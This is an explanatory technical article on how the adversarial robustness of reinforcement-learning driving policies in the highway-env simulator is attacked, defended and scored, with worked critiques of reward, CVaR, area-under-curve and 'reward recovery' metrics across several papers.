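# Measuring the adversarial robustness of reinforcement-learning driving policies: reward recovery, collision rate, baselines and small numbers of seeds

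## How a driving policy is attacked, defended and tested

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward after each action, so that over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn more. Researchers use this method to train driving policies, which are neural networks that take in a description of the traffic and output a driving decision, such as a lane change. An attacker who slightly alters a network's inputs can often change its output, and on a motorway one wrong lane change may be enough to cause a crash. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a policy keeps driving well under such interference.

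Many defences exist, and the researchers who propose them usually test them in simulation. They measure how much reward the car collects under attack, how much of the lost reward the defence recovers, and how often the car crashes. The meaning of these scores depends a good deal on how the test works.

### The policy and its simulator

highway-env is a free simulator of simplified motorway traffic. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software for reinforcement learning, maintains it. By default the policy gets no camera picture, only a small table of numbers. According to Farama Foundation's *Observations*, each row describes one vehicle, with the car's own row first. The default size is five vehicles by five features: a presence flag, the position along the road (x) and across it (y), and the speed in each direction (vx and vy). The simulator scales all values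 into a fixed range and gives the other vehicles' positions and speeds relative to the car itself. If fewer than four other vehicles are near, rows of zeros fill the gap. Here is such a table with the documentation's example values, where 100 metres, or 20 metres per second, counts as 1:

| Row | presence | x | y | vx | vy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| own car | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0 |
| vehicle 1 | 1 | −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
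| vehicle 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.075 | 0 |
| vehicle 3 | 1 | 0.172 | 0.065 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vehicle 2, then, is 8 metres ahead, 4 metres to one side and 1.5 metres per second slower than the car.

The policy uses this table to pick one of five actions: lane left, idle, lane right, faster or slower. Farama Foundation's *Actions* explains that these high-level actions set a target lane and a target speed, and built-in controllers do the steering and accelerating. An impossible action, such as a lane change to the left from the leftmost lane, counts as idle.

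One simulated drive, from reset to crash, completion or time limit, is an episode. The defaults in Farama Foundation's *Highway* put the car on a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles for 40 seconds, with one decision per second. After each decision the simulator pays out a reward, which for a car on the road comes to

reward = (1 + 0.4·v + 0.1·l − c) / 1.5

where v rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, l rises from 0 in the leftmost lane to 1 in the rightmost, and c is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1. The return is the total over the episode, at most 40 under these settings, and papers often call its average over many episodes the "mean reward". A crash costs only two-thirds of a point directly. But it also ends the episode, and the car loses whatever it would have earned in the remaining seconds.

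A common policy for this task is the deep Q-network, or DQN. For an observation s and each possible action a, the network estimates a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking a now and driving well afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ · max Q(s′, a′), where max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value the network currently assigns to any action at the next observation s′, and γ is a discount factor, usually slightly below 1, that makes later reward count for less. After training, the policy computes five values, one for each action, and takes the action with the highest. A disturbance of the input therefore affects the drive only if it changes which action has the highest value.

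During training, the network starts from random weights, tries random actions and meets random traffic. A training seed is the number that fixes all of these. A new training seed gives a new policy, which may drive differently even with the same code. During testing, every reset in the Farama Foundation's source code places the other vehicles at random and varies their behaviour. An evaluation seed fixes this second kind of randomness. A hundred test drives with one trained network therefore test a single policy in a hundred traffic situations.

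### Changing the observation

In an observation attack, someone alters the table of numbers on its way to the policy and leaves the road alone. Zhang, Chen and colleagues put this into a formal model, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and it has become the usual starting point. Write s for the true state at some moment. The attacker picks a change δ, the policy receives s + δ and chooses its action a from that, and the simulator then computes the next state from the true s and a. The attacker may not change the observation without limit. In the version that Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use for continuous observations, every entry of δ must satisfy

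−ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

and ε is the perturbation budget. As they point out, any loss under such an attack comes from the policy choosing a poor action, since the rewards and the physics stay as they were.

How much harm a given ε allows depends on the scaling. In the example table, an ε of 0.05 lets the attacker make vehicle 2 appear anywhere from 3 to 13 metres ahead, and anywhere from 1 metre on one side to 9 metres on the other, which includes directly in front of the car. This is a noticeable change. With an ε of 0.005, the vehicle's apparent position moves by half a metre at most, an error that a decent sensor might make by itself. Zhang and colleagues recommend their model for sensor error as well as for malicious attacks. Their example is a car that plans a safe route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall.

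They also proved that in a toy problem with three states, the policy that is best without an attacker earns no reward when there is one, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. They also showed that there may be no policy that is best in every state against the strongest possible attacker, so a defender sometimes has to accept worse performance in one state to improve it in another.

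To find a damaging δ, an attacker who knows the network can use its gradient, which tells for each input number whether raising it would push the output in a chosen direction. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) takes one step:

s_adv = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J(π, s, a))

Here π is the policy, a the action it would have taken, and J a loss function that grows as the network's output moves away from that action. Taking the sign of the gradient means that every entry of s with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, up or down. The method is fast because it needs the gradient only once per decision, but crude because the best direction at s may not be the best a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient for each one and moving the result back inside the ±ε limits whenever it falls outside them.

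Both methods are white-box attacks, meaning they assume that the attacker can read the network's weights. In *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022) concede that this assumption is often unrealistic, but defend it as a way for designers to examine the worst case. That seems right for a laboratory test, but it means that a crash rate under FGSM in a simulator does not predict crashes on a real road.

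### Filtering the input or retraining the policy

A defender can screen the policy's input or change the policy itself. Demontis and colleagues make roughly this distinction between reactive defences, which detect an attack or clean up the altered input, and proactive ones, which harden the system in advance. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a later survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), lists five classes of defence. Four of them (adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning and defensive distillation) work mainly through training, and only adversarial detection works at run time.

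A run-time filter is a function f between the sensor and the policy. The policy acts on f(s + δ), which should ideally be close to the true state s. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one recent filter, DMBP, in its related work. DMBP uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to recover the true state from the perturbed one. Filters are practical because they don't require retraining, but a filter that smooths away an attack may also smooth away a real car that has just braked.

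Retraining usually means adversarial training, in which the policy learns from attacked observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early form that periodically adds perturbed states to the store of past experience from which a DQN learns. Zhang and colleagues report that this approach raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5 on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. They proved that the loss an attacker can cause is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted δ can produce. Their own method therefore adds a penalty to the training objective whenever a small change in the observation shifts the policy's choice.

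Recent driving defences combine these ideas with a learned attacker. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), the attacker is a second policy that can make only a limited number of perturbations, which encourages it to keep them for dangerous moments. The driving policy is trained under a constraint that limits how much its response to an attacked observation can differ from its response to the clean one. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also uses an attacker that learns to find the driving agent's critical weaknesses.

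Venkatesh and colleagues studied a method that belongs to both families. It trains on attacked observations, and at run time it considers every true state that could have produced the observation, finds each action's lowest value over those states, and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. They added and removed these parts on two grid worlds and a pole-balancing task, and found that most of the protection came from the run-time rule. Training on attacked data with the ordinary learning target gave about the same results as no defence. These problems are small and very different from driving, but the result shows why a defence's components should be tested separately before one of them is credited with its success. On the simplest grid, the run-time rule also reduced performance when there was no attack, because it kept guarding against states the agent was not in.

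### An experiment with three filters

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, July 2025) describes a driving experiment that is small enough to follow in full and has most of the features that matter for scoring a defence. The researchers trained a DQN on the highway scenario of highway-env for 6,000 episodes without any attack, then froze the network. At every decision during the test, they applied FGSM to the observation, filtered the result, and let the policy act on the filtered observation.

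They tested three filters individually. Random noise adds a small random number between −η and η to each entry and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. The autoencoder, a small neural network trained to reproduce 5,000 clean observations, is meant to pull attacked observations back towards normal ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which clean observations vary most, then rebuilds each incoming observation from those directions alone. The fourth defence, which they propose and call an ensemble, is the plain average of the three outputs.

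Some details of the design are odd. Random noise averages out to zero, so it does not cancel δ and can only disturb whatever pattern the attack relies on. Clipping at 0 would also distort the input if the policy received highway-env's default observation, as the 5 × 5 input suggests. In that observation, every slower vehicle has a negative relative speed, and clipping would make it appear to match the car's own speed. In one sample observation that the Farama Foundation prints, this would affect all nine other cars. Mohan and colleagues may have rescaled the numbers first, but they do not mention it. An autoencoder normally removes noise by squeezing its input through a narrow middle layer. This one takes 25 numbers and has a middle layer of 64, so it has room to copy its input, attack included. The paper does not address whether it learned to do so.

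Each condition ran for 100 test episodes, with fixed seeds for the resets and the action choices. Mohan and colleagues then repeated the evaluation on highway-env's merge scenario, where the car is already on the main road and, according to Farama Foundation's *Merge*, has to keep its speed up while making room for vehicles joining from a ramp. In their results below, the figure after ± is the reported standard deviation, and a collision rate of 0.50 means half the episodes ended in a crash.

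| Condition | Highway: mean return | Highway: collision rate | Merge: mean return | Merge: collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 ± 20.99 | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 11.93 ± 0.50 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| FGSM, no defence | 5.87 ± 4.13 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 2.90 ± 0.92 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |
| FGSM, random noise | 6.57 ± 4.77 | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 7.85 ± 1.19 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM, autoencoder | 6.94 ± 4.86 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 7.83 ± 1.12 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
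| FGSM, PCA | 7.15 ± 5.34 | 0.26 ± 0.06 | 8.07 ± 1.19 | 0.39 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM, average of the three | 18.38 ± 11.26 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 11.49 ± 0.28 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |

On the highway, the attack cuts the mean return by about four-fifths and raises crashes from 3 to 50 per 100 drives. Any single filter halves the crashes there but adds barely one point of return. The average of the three filters does far better than any one alone, and in the merge scenario it comes close to performance without an attack.

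Averaging the three filters' outputs works much better than using any one filter, and Mohan and colleagues suggest this is because each filter contributes something different and the others compensate when one fails. A simpler possibility is that the filters make errors in different directions, so the errors partly cancel. Since the DQN changes its action only when another action's value overtakes the highest one, a modest reduction in error could restore many correct decisions at once. Either explanation would fit the table. Testing pairs of filters or measuring how far each output lies from the true observation would help to distinguish them, but the paper reports neither.

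Mohan and colleagues also leave out much that a reader would need to repeat the test. They do not give values for ε or η, or specify the loss J, the number of PCA components, the reward function or the time limit. The highway figures do not fit the simulator's defaults, under which returns lie between 0 and 40. Returns in that range with a mean of 30.63 cannot have a standard deviation above about 17, but the table lists 20.99. Either the episodes were longer or the rewards larger than the default, or that column holds something other than the spread of returns over episodes. It is also unclear whether the merge results come from the policy trained on the highway or from a second one. The paper reports no repeated training runs, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues ran 500 seeds on their simplest grid, where a run takes very little compute.

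The highway results leave it unclear whether averaging three filters restores most of the lost driving performance. Mohan and colleagues compare the filtered return of 18.38 with the attacked return in one place and with the clean return in another. They never run the filters without an attack, so it is unknown how well the filtered policy would drive normally. The attack was a single gradient step (FGSM) of unknown size, calculated on the policy without the filters, whereas an adaptive attacker would include them in the calculation. The results also describe only one trained network on 100 drives, and another training seed might have produced a network that FGSM hurts less, or one that the filters do not help.

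## Mean return under attack

The 18.38 that Mohan and colleagues report for their averaged filters is a mean return under attack. For a policy π (with its defence, if it has one), an attack A and a perturbation budget ε, this number estimates

J(π, A, ε) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards of one episode and E is the average over everything that chance decides: the traffic, and any randomness in the policy, the defence or the attack. Nobody can observe J directly, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the plain mean over test drives is an unbiased estimate of it. More drives make the estimate more precise, but it still describes one policy against one attack.

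Some researchers also discount later rewards when they report results. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a factor of 0.99 per step. At that rate, 40 steps with a reward of 1 add up to 33.1 instead of 40, so researchers need to state which sum they report.

### One attack or the worst attack

A defender would rather know the worst-case return, the lowest J that any attack within the budget can cause:

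J_worst(π, ε) = min J(π, A, ε) over all attacks A within ε

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, define the worst-case return this way and explain why it is practically impossible to compute. Finding the worst δ for a single observation is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large network. The possibilities also multiply over time. With highway-env's five actions and 40 decisions, there are about 10²⁸ action sequences. A test with FGSM or PGD therefore gives only an upper limit on the worst-case return, which may be far lower.

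The same paper, which introduced a training method called RADIAL, offers a substitute that takes little computation. A verification algorithm calculates the lowest and highest value that the network could give each action under any permitted δ. If an action's highest value reaches the highest of all the actions' lowest values, an attacker might be able to force that action. The greedy worst-case return is the policy's return if it always takes whichever of these actions had the lowest value before the attack. Some results on Atari video games follow, with an ε of 1/255, about one step of pixel brightness. A3C is a standard training method without a defence, and SA-DQN is the DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained with their penalty.

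| Game and network | No attack | PGD | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, A3C | 1,109 | 1,102.5 | 0.5 |
| Pong, A3C | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 |

On Pong, A3C keeps a perfect score under PGD and gets the lowest possible score in the greedy calculation. The true worst case lies between the two. A greedy figure may be too low because the verification bounds can be loose, especially for a network trained without them, and loose bounds may allow actions that no real δ would produce. It may also be too high, because taking the worst action at each step does not always give the lowest total return. In the last row, the greedy figure exceeds the return without an attack, but the difference is within the noise of 20 runs.

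PGD attacks sometimes raise the return. On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, the RADIAL-DQN scored 33.2 without an attack and 33.4 under an attack with an ε of 3/255. On the platform game CoinRun, another RADIAL policy went from 7.12 to 7.34 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that their PGD attack only tries to change the policy's action, which may be an improvement if the original action was not the best one available. They see this as a weakness of such attacks. The explanation is plausible, but these rises are weak evidence for it, because each is only about one standard error of the difference and could be due to chance.

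Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) report a much larger rise in a later benchmark, *RoAd-RL*, where a weak policy for landing a spacecraft scored up to 1.47 times its clean result under attack. They warn against reading this as robustness and suggest that the perturbations acted as noise that happened to help.

An attacker can always choose no perturbation (δ = 0), so the worst-case return cannot exceed the clean return. An attack that raises the return is therefore weaker than no attack, and testing with it gives almost no evidence that the policy is robust.

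### What a driving return adds up

An attacked policy's return also depends on what its designers chose to reward. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* gives the general form for most highway-env scenarios as

R = a · (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) − b · collision

where v is the car's speed and a and b are weights. The highway reward from the previous section has this form, with a = 0.4 and b = 1, plus the small bonus for keeping to the right. The simulator then adds 1 to the sum and divides by 1.5.

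Contrary to the documentation, this rescaling can change which policy is best unless all episodes last equally long. When a crash can end the episode, adding a constant to every step rewards the car for staying on the road. The documentation's ban on negative rewards implicitly reflects this effect, because a car that loses points every second may do best to crash and stop the losses.

The constant makes up a large part of the return. A car that never exceeds 20 metres per second and stays in the leftmost lane earns 0.67 per step, or 26.7 over 40 steps. The fastest possible car in the rightmost lane earns 40. If it crashes at the 28th step, it earns 27.3, which is more than the slow car earns without crashing.

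The experiment with three filters can be checked against these numbers. Without an attack, Mohan and colleagues report a mean return of 30.63, which takes at least 31 steps at a maximum of 1 per step. Under attack, they report a mean of 5.87, with half of the drives free of crashes. At 0.67 or more per step, those crash-free drives alone would raise the mean above 5.87 if they lasted longer than 17 steps. No single time limit fits both results, so either the experiment did not use the default reward or the collision column does not show the share of drives that crashed. A reward without the constant could fit, because slow cars would then earn almost nothing. In that case, the single filters may have prevented crashes but left the car driving very slowly, which would explain why they halved the collision rate but barely raised the return.

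Returns from different scenarios aren't comparable either. In the merge scenario, the Farama Foundation sets the speed weight at 0.2, half the highway value, and adds penalties for changing lanes and for a term it calls merging speed. The averaged filters' returns of 18.38 on the highway and 11.49 in the merge scenario are therefore in different units.

### A faster car that crashes

A simpler reward, which *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* uses, is

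r = v / v_max − c

where c is 1 if the car crashes at that step and 0 otherwise. Suppose that v_max is 15 metres per second, that a drive lasts 30 steps unless the car crashes, and that two cars drive at constant speeds of 12.97 and 10.98 metres per second. These are average speeds of two policies in that study. Neither of them crashed without an attack, so the crash here is hypothetical.

Fast car, crashes at step 28: 28 × 12.97/15 − 1 ≈ 23.2

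Slow car, never crashes: 30 × 10.98/15 ≈ 22.0

The car that crashes gets the higher return. An early crash lowers the return more, with the fast car getting 25.9 when it does not crash and 12.0 when it crashes at step 15, halfway through the drive. But it could crash at that point in 28 of every 100 drives and still have a slightly higher mean return than the car that never crashes. A defence that raises the return under attack may therefore have made the car safer, or may only have made it drive faster between crashes.

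Designers can prevent this by penalising crashes more heavily. In the merging task of *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), the evaluation reward deducts the maximum number of steps for each collision. With a deduction of 30 in the example above, the fast car's 23.2 would become −5.8. Xie and Liu's reward has no crash term. It penalises closeness to other vehicles at every step, and they count a collision when the distance falls below half a metre. By their formula, a car loses at least 385 points in the step when it collides, while the speed penalty for standing still is 6 points per step. They still report the collision rate separately.

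*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that designers usually set a fixed collision penalty by hand. A near-miss then scores the same as a safe drive, so an attack that makes a car pass too close to its neighbours may not change the return. The penalty is also often too small. Knox and colleagues used nine published driving rewards to compare a trip that went well until the car crashed halfway with one in which the car stayed parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher return. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored better. Even under the strictest reward, it could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

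The simple speed reward also fails this test, since the fast car earns 12.0 for half a trip and a parked car earns nothing. The highway-env default passes because 40 steps at 0.67 are worth more than 20 steps at 1. But it passes only because of the constant, which gives little protection later in the drive, as the crash at the 28th decision shows.

A high crash penalty at the start of training may teach a policy that still drives badly never to move, which is a practical reason to keep the penalty low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the driving improves. Researchers can also score a finished policy with a stricter reward than the one used in training, but they should report the scores under both.

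### Why researchers still report return

The mean return is worth reporting because the policy was trained to maximize it. If it falls under attack, the attacker has made the policy worse at the task it was trained for, even if the reward is a poor measure of driving. Knox and colleagues also point out that when researchers report only other measures, such as crashes, readers can't tell whether bad driving comes from poor learning or from a poor reward.

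Mean return also falls when an attack does harm without causing a crash. Suppose an attack makes the fast car detect obstacles that aren't there, so that it slows to 5 metres per second. Its return under the simple reward falls from 25.9 to 10.0, while its collision rate stays at zero. A car that blocks a motorway in this way has failed and may endanger others.

Two of the comparison policies in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) show that neither collision rate nor speed is enough to judge a policy, even during training without an attacker. One had a collision rate of only 0.083, largely because it did not move. The other, trained on a weighted sum of speed, collisions, lane position and smooth steering, was the fastest of the comparison policies at 25 kilometres per hour, but had a collision rate of 0.293. A return combines speed and collisions using weights that the designer chose, often by trial and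 error. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had adjusted them until the policy drove acceptably.

### Rare disasters

Even with a sensible reward, a few terrible drives barely change the mean return. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the returns of the worst episodes. At the 5% level, it is the mean of the lowest 5% of returns.

Suppose that under some attack the fast car completes 95 of 100 drives, with a return of 25.9 each, and crashes at the third step in the other five, with a return of 1.6 each. The slow car completes all 100 drives.

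| | Mean return | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast car, 5 early crashes | 24.7 | 13.8 | 1.6 |
| Slow car, no crashes | 22.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

The fast car has the higher mean return, but the slow car has the higher CVaR at both levels. The choice of level matters, because the 10% CVaR averages the fast car's five crashes with five normal drives. CVaR also needs many episodes. In a test of 100 drives, the 5% CVaR averages only five, and one fewer early crash would raise the fast car's value from 1.6 to about 6.5.

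Worst-case return is the average over traffic under the most damaging attack, whereas CVaR keeps the attack fixed and averages only the drives with the lowest return. Any fault in the reward also affects CVaR, so the worst drives by return are not always the most dangerous. If the fast car crashed at step 28 instead of step 3, each crash would score 23.2, and the car's CVaR at 5% would be higher than the slow car's 22.0.

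The RoAd-RL software includes CVaR as a measure, but the benchmark results that Mohan, Kriegl and Schön publish with it are based on the mean.

### One number for many attack sizes

Measuring return at a single attack size ε can also mislead. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a simulated running robot, each against attacks of one fixed size, then tested them over a range of sizes. Each policy was robust mainly at the size it had trained on and did not do well against much weaker or much stronger attacks. Testing only at the training size would have overstated the robustness of all of them.

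One remedy is to plot the return against ε and measure the area under the curve. Divided by the area for a policy that keeps its clean return J_clean throughout, it becomes

AUC = ∫ J(π, A, ε) dε / (ε_max · J_clean)

with the integral running from 0 to ε_max, the largest budget in the test. A policy that loses nothing scores 1. RoAd-RL uses a measure of this kind, with tests at 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05.

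A policy that keeps its full return up to an attack strength of 0.025 and then falls in a straight line to zero at 0.05 scores 0.75, with 0.5 from the first half of the range and 0.25 from the triangle in the second half. A policy that loses a quarter of its return under even the smallest attack and never loses more also scores about 0.75. A user who expects only weak attacks would want the first policy, and one who expects strong attacks would want the second, but neither can tell the two policies apart from the area alone.

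The spacing of the tests adds to the problem. If one joins the five points with straight lines, as is usual, each return has a fixed weight in the total:

| ε | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% |

A complete collapse at the largest budget therefore lowers the score by only a quarter. The tests also skip every budget between 0.025 and 0.05, which is half of the range. The true area is just over 0.5 if the policy's return drops to zero just after 0.025, and nearly 1 if it drops just before 0.05, but the calculated score is 0.75 in both cases.

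The result also depends on the largest attack size tested. For the same policy, testing up to 0.025 would give a perfect score of 1, while testing up to 0.1, with the return still at zero, would give 0.375. Schott and colleagues avoid these difficulties by showing the whole curve, which includes the attack size at which the return begins to fall.

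## Reward recovery: how much of the lost return a defence restores

Mohan and colleagues report their highway result as two different percentages. Their abstract says mean return rose by over 213%, from 5.87 to 18.38, while their discussion says the averaged filters recover more than 60% of the original performance. Both figures are correct. The first divides the gain by the starting return of 5.87, and the second divides 18.38 by the original return. A third common calculation, which divides the gain by the return lost to the attack, gives 51%.

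Write C for the mean return of the undefended policy without an attack, A for its return under attack, and D for the return under the same attack with the defence. The three calculations are

relative gain = (D − A) / A

retention ratio = D / C

gap closed = (D − A) / (C − A)

On the highway, the attack costs 30.63 − 5.87 = 24.76 points and the averaged filters win back 12.51 of them. That is 213% of what the attacked policy earned and 51% of what it lost. The same calculations for one single filter (PCA) and for the merge scenario give:

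| Scenario and defence | Relative gain | Retention ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, PCA | 22% | 23% | 5% |
| Highway, average of three filters | 213% | 60% | 51% |
| Merge, PCA | 178% | 68% | 57% |
| Merge, average of three filters | 296% | 96% | 95% |

A defence that has no effect scores zero on relative gain and gap closed, but not on retention. The undefended highway policy keeps 19% of its return under attack, so almost all of the 23% retained with PCA would be retained without it.

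Relative gain has no fixed maximum. Restoring all of the lost return would be a gain of 422% on the highway and 311% in the merge scenario, so gains in the two scenarios are not on the same scale. The highway average has a larger relative gain than PCA in the merge scenario, although PCA closes more of its gap. Relative gain also grows with the damage to the undefended policy. If a stronger attack had cut A from 5.87 to 2.00 and left D at 18.38, relative gain would have risen to 819%, while retention would have stayed at 60% and gap closed would have risen only to 57%.

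Relative gain and retention also depend on the zero point of the reward. If a designer adds 10 points to every drive, the relative gain on the highway falls from 213% to 79% and retention rises from 60% to 70%, although the cars drive no differently. Gap closed stays at 51% because the extra points cancel in both differences. They no longer cancel if the designer adds a constant to every step, as highway-env does, and some drives end early.

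### Different meanings of "recovery"

Researchers use "recovery" to mean gap closed, relative gain or retention ratio. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested image filters on agents that control simulated robots from camera pictures, and its "defense recovery" is the gap closed. In the RoAd-RL benchmark, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön report a "relative recovery" of about 27% for a filter that averages recent observations. This is the relative gain from raising a score from 0.590 to 0.752. The score is itself a retention ratio, calculated as the normalised area under the return curve. Measured as gap closed, the same improvement would be 40%.

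Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, define robustness as a policy's change in return under attack divided by its own clean return. This equals the retention ratio minus 1. For a retrained policy, the clean return can differ greatly from C.

Other researchers fix both ends of the scale in advance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, use

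score = 100 · (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the measured return and the two reference returns are the same for every method on a task. R_min usually comes from a policy that acts at random, and R_max from a good policy or the task's maximum. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) does the same with a random policy and an ordinary trained one. These scores resemble gap closed, but their zero is random behaviour instead of the attacked policy, so they show how well a policy performs and not how much a defence contributed. ARB4WM's "clean-normalized" area under the curve also has a fixed divisor, despite its name: 1,000 on one set of tasks and 1 on the other. An agent with a clean score of 859 would get about 0.86 on the first set even if no attack affected it.

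Two training methods build similar quantities into their objectives. Schott and colleagues constrain their attacks so that the policy can still recover a chosen share of the gap between worst-case and clean return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the return lost under attack to a set share of the clean return. If that limit is 10% and the clean return is positive, the policy should retain at least 90% of the clean return.

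### Returns near zero or below it

Relative gain fails when the attacked return is close to zero. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) defends game-playing agents against backdoors, which are hidden faults that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a pattern in the picture. Its scores for four patterns, with the ratios calculated from them, are:

| Pattern | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | Relative gain | Gap closed |
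|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.000 | 0.033 | 0.950 | 2,779% | 95% |
| Equal | 1.000 | −0.127 | 0.973 | −866% | 98% |
| Cross | 0.940 | −0.147 | 0.787 | −635% | 86% |
| Checkerboard | 1.000 | 0.053 | 0.880 | 1,560% | 87% |

The defence works about equally well in all four cases, and gap closed reflects this. The relative gains are meaningless. Even their signs depend on chance, since the score of 0.033 has a reported standard deviation of 0.145 and could easily have been negative.

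*RECLAIM* (2026) tests a defence for robots against adversarial patches in their camera view. Without the defence, the success rate under attack is zero, so the relative gain is undefined. The paper sensibly reports the rise in percentage points instead, from 0.00% to 52.92%. Because the attacked rate is zero, retention and gap closed are equal, and both are 77% given the clean success rate of 68.75%.

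Retention is misleading when the clean return is negative. In one of the tasks that Chen and colleagues use, a robot arm pushes an object, and the reward is never positive. Their reference returns are −23.97 for a trained policy and −146.2 for a random one. An attack that reduced the trained policy to random behaviour would therefore give a retention of 610%. Gap closed still works because it uses only differences between returns.

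*WMAttack* (2026) measures the damage from an attack as (C − A) / (|C| + 1), where A is again the attacked return. The absolute value keeps the sign right for negative returns, and the added 1 prevents division by zero. But the added 1 also makes the result depend on the scale of the score. If an attack cuts the return from 1,000 to 0, the damage is 0.999, but if it cuts a success rate from 1 to 0, the damage is only 0.5, even though both policies have lost their entire score.

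### An attack that does almost nothing

Gap closed breaks down when the attack causes little or no loss, because its denominator C − A is then close to zero. RoAd-RL contains such a case. A DQN on the highway scored 1.001 times its clean result under JSMA, an attack that changes only a few entries of the observation. With a defence that rounds the observation to coarse steps, the score fell to 0.938. The formula gives

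(0.938 − 1.001) / (1 − 1.001) = 63

or 6,300% of the gap closed, by a defence that lowered the return. Two negative numbers have produced a large positive one.

Retention gives less extreme values but can mislead more easily. For another highway policy in the same benchmark, the score stayed at 1.000 under all three attacks, both without a defence and with each of the six defences. A paper on any one of these defences could truthfully state that it retained 100% of the clean return under attack, and a reader who did not see the undefended result would think the defence gave excellent protection.

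Very small gaps also distort averages. ARB4WM averages the share of the gap closed across attack sizes, tasks and models. Suppose a weak attack lowers the return by 1 point and the defence lowers it by 3 more, while a strong attack lowers it by 50 points and the defence restores 40. The two ratios, −300% and 80%, average −110%. Adding up the points first gives 37 restored out of 51 lost, or 73%. On a single task, the pooled figure is the better summary because the weak attack no longer outweighs the strong one. Across tasks with different rewards, researchers would first have to put the returns on a common scale, as Chen and colleagues do.

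### Weak policies and costly defences

A policy with little to lose can look very robust. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest attacker they could produce, on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant:

| Ant policy | No attack | Milder attack ("Critic") | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,381 | 4,696 | −3,107 |
| Training against an attacker | 1,709 | 1,976 | 1,648 |

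Under the most damaging attack, the second policy keeps 96% of its own clean return and is clearly the better choice. It also scores higher on this measure under the milder attack, with 116% against the ordinary policy's 87%, although it earns less than half as much. Dividing by the ordinary policy's clean return corrects this, and the second policy then retains 37% under the milder attack and 31% under the most damaging one. It closes 56% of the gap under the most damaging attack. The rest of the gap remains mainly because the policy walks badly even without an attack.

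To separate that cost from the remaining effect of the attack, one needs a fourth return, C_D, which the defended policy earns without an attack:

C − D = (C − C_D) + (C_D − D)

A defended policy under attack can earn less than the undefended policy earns without an attack, both because the defence itself lowers the return and because the attack still does some damage. Andam and colleagues report the four returns needed to separate these losses for a simulated running robot. Their base method earned 5,666.4 without an attack and −88.8 under the worst of three attack types. Adding a penalty for changes in the policy's choices brought these returns to 4,786.4 and 4,396.7, which closed 78% of the gap. Of the 1,269.7 points still missing, the penalty accounts for 880.0 and the attack for 389.7. A stronger penalty might therefore increase the shortfall.

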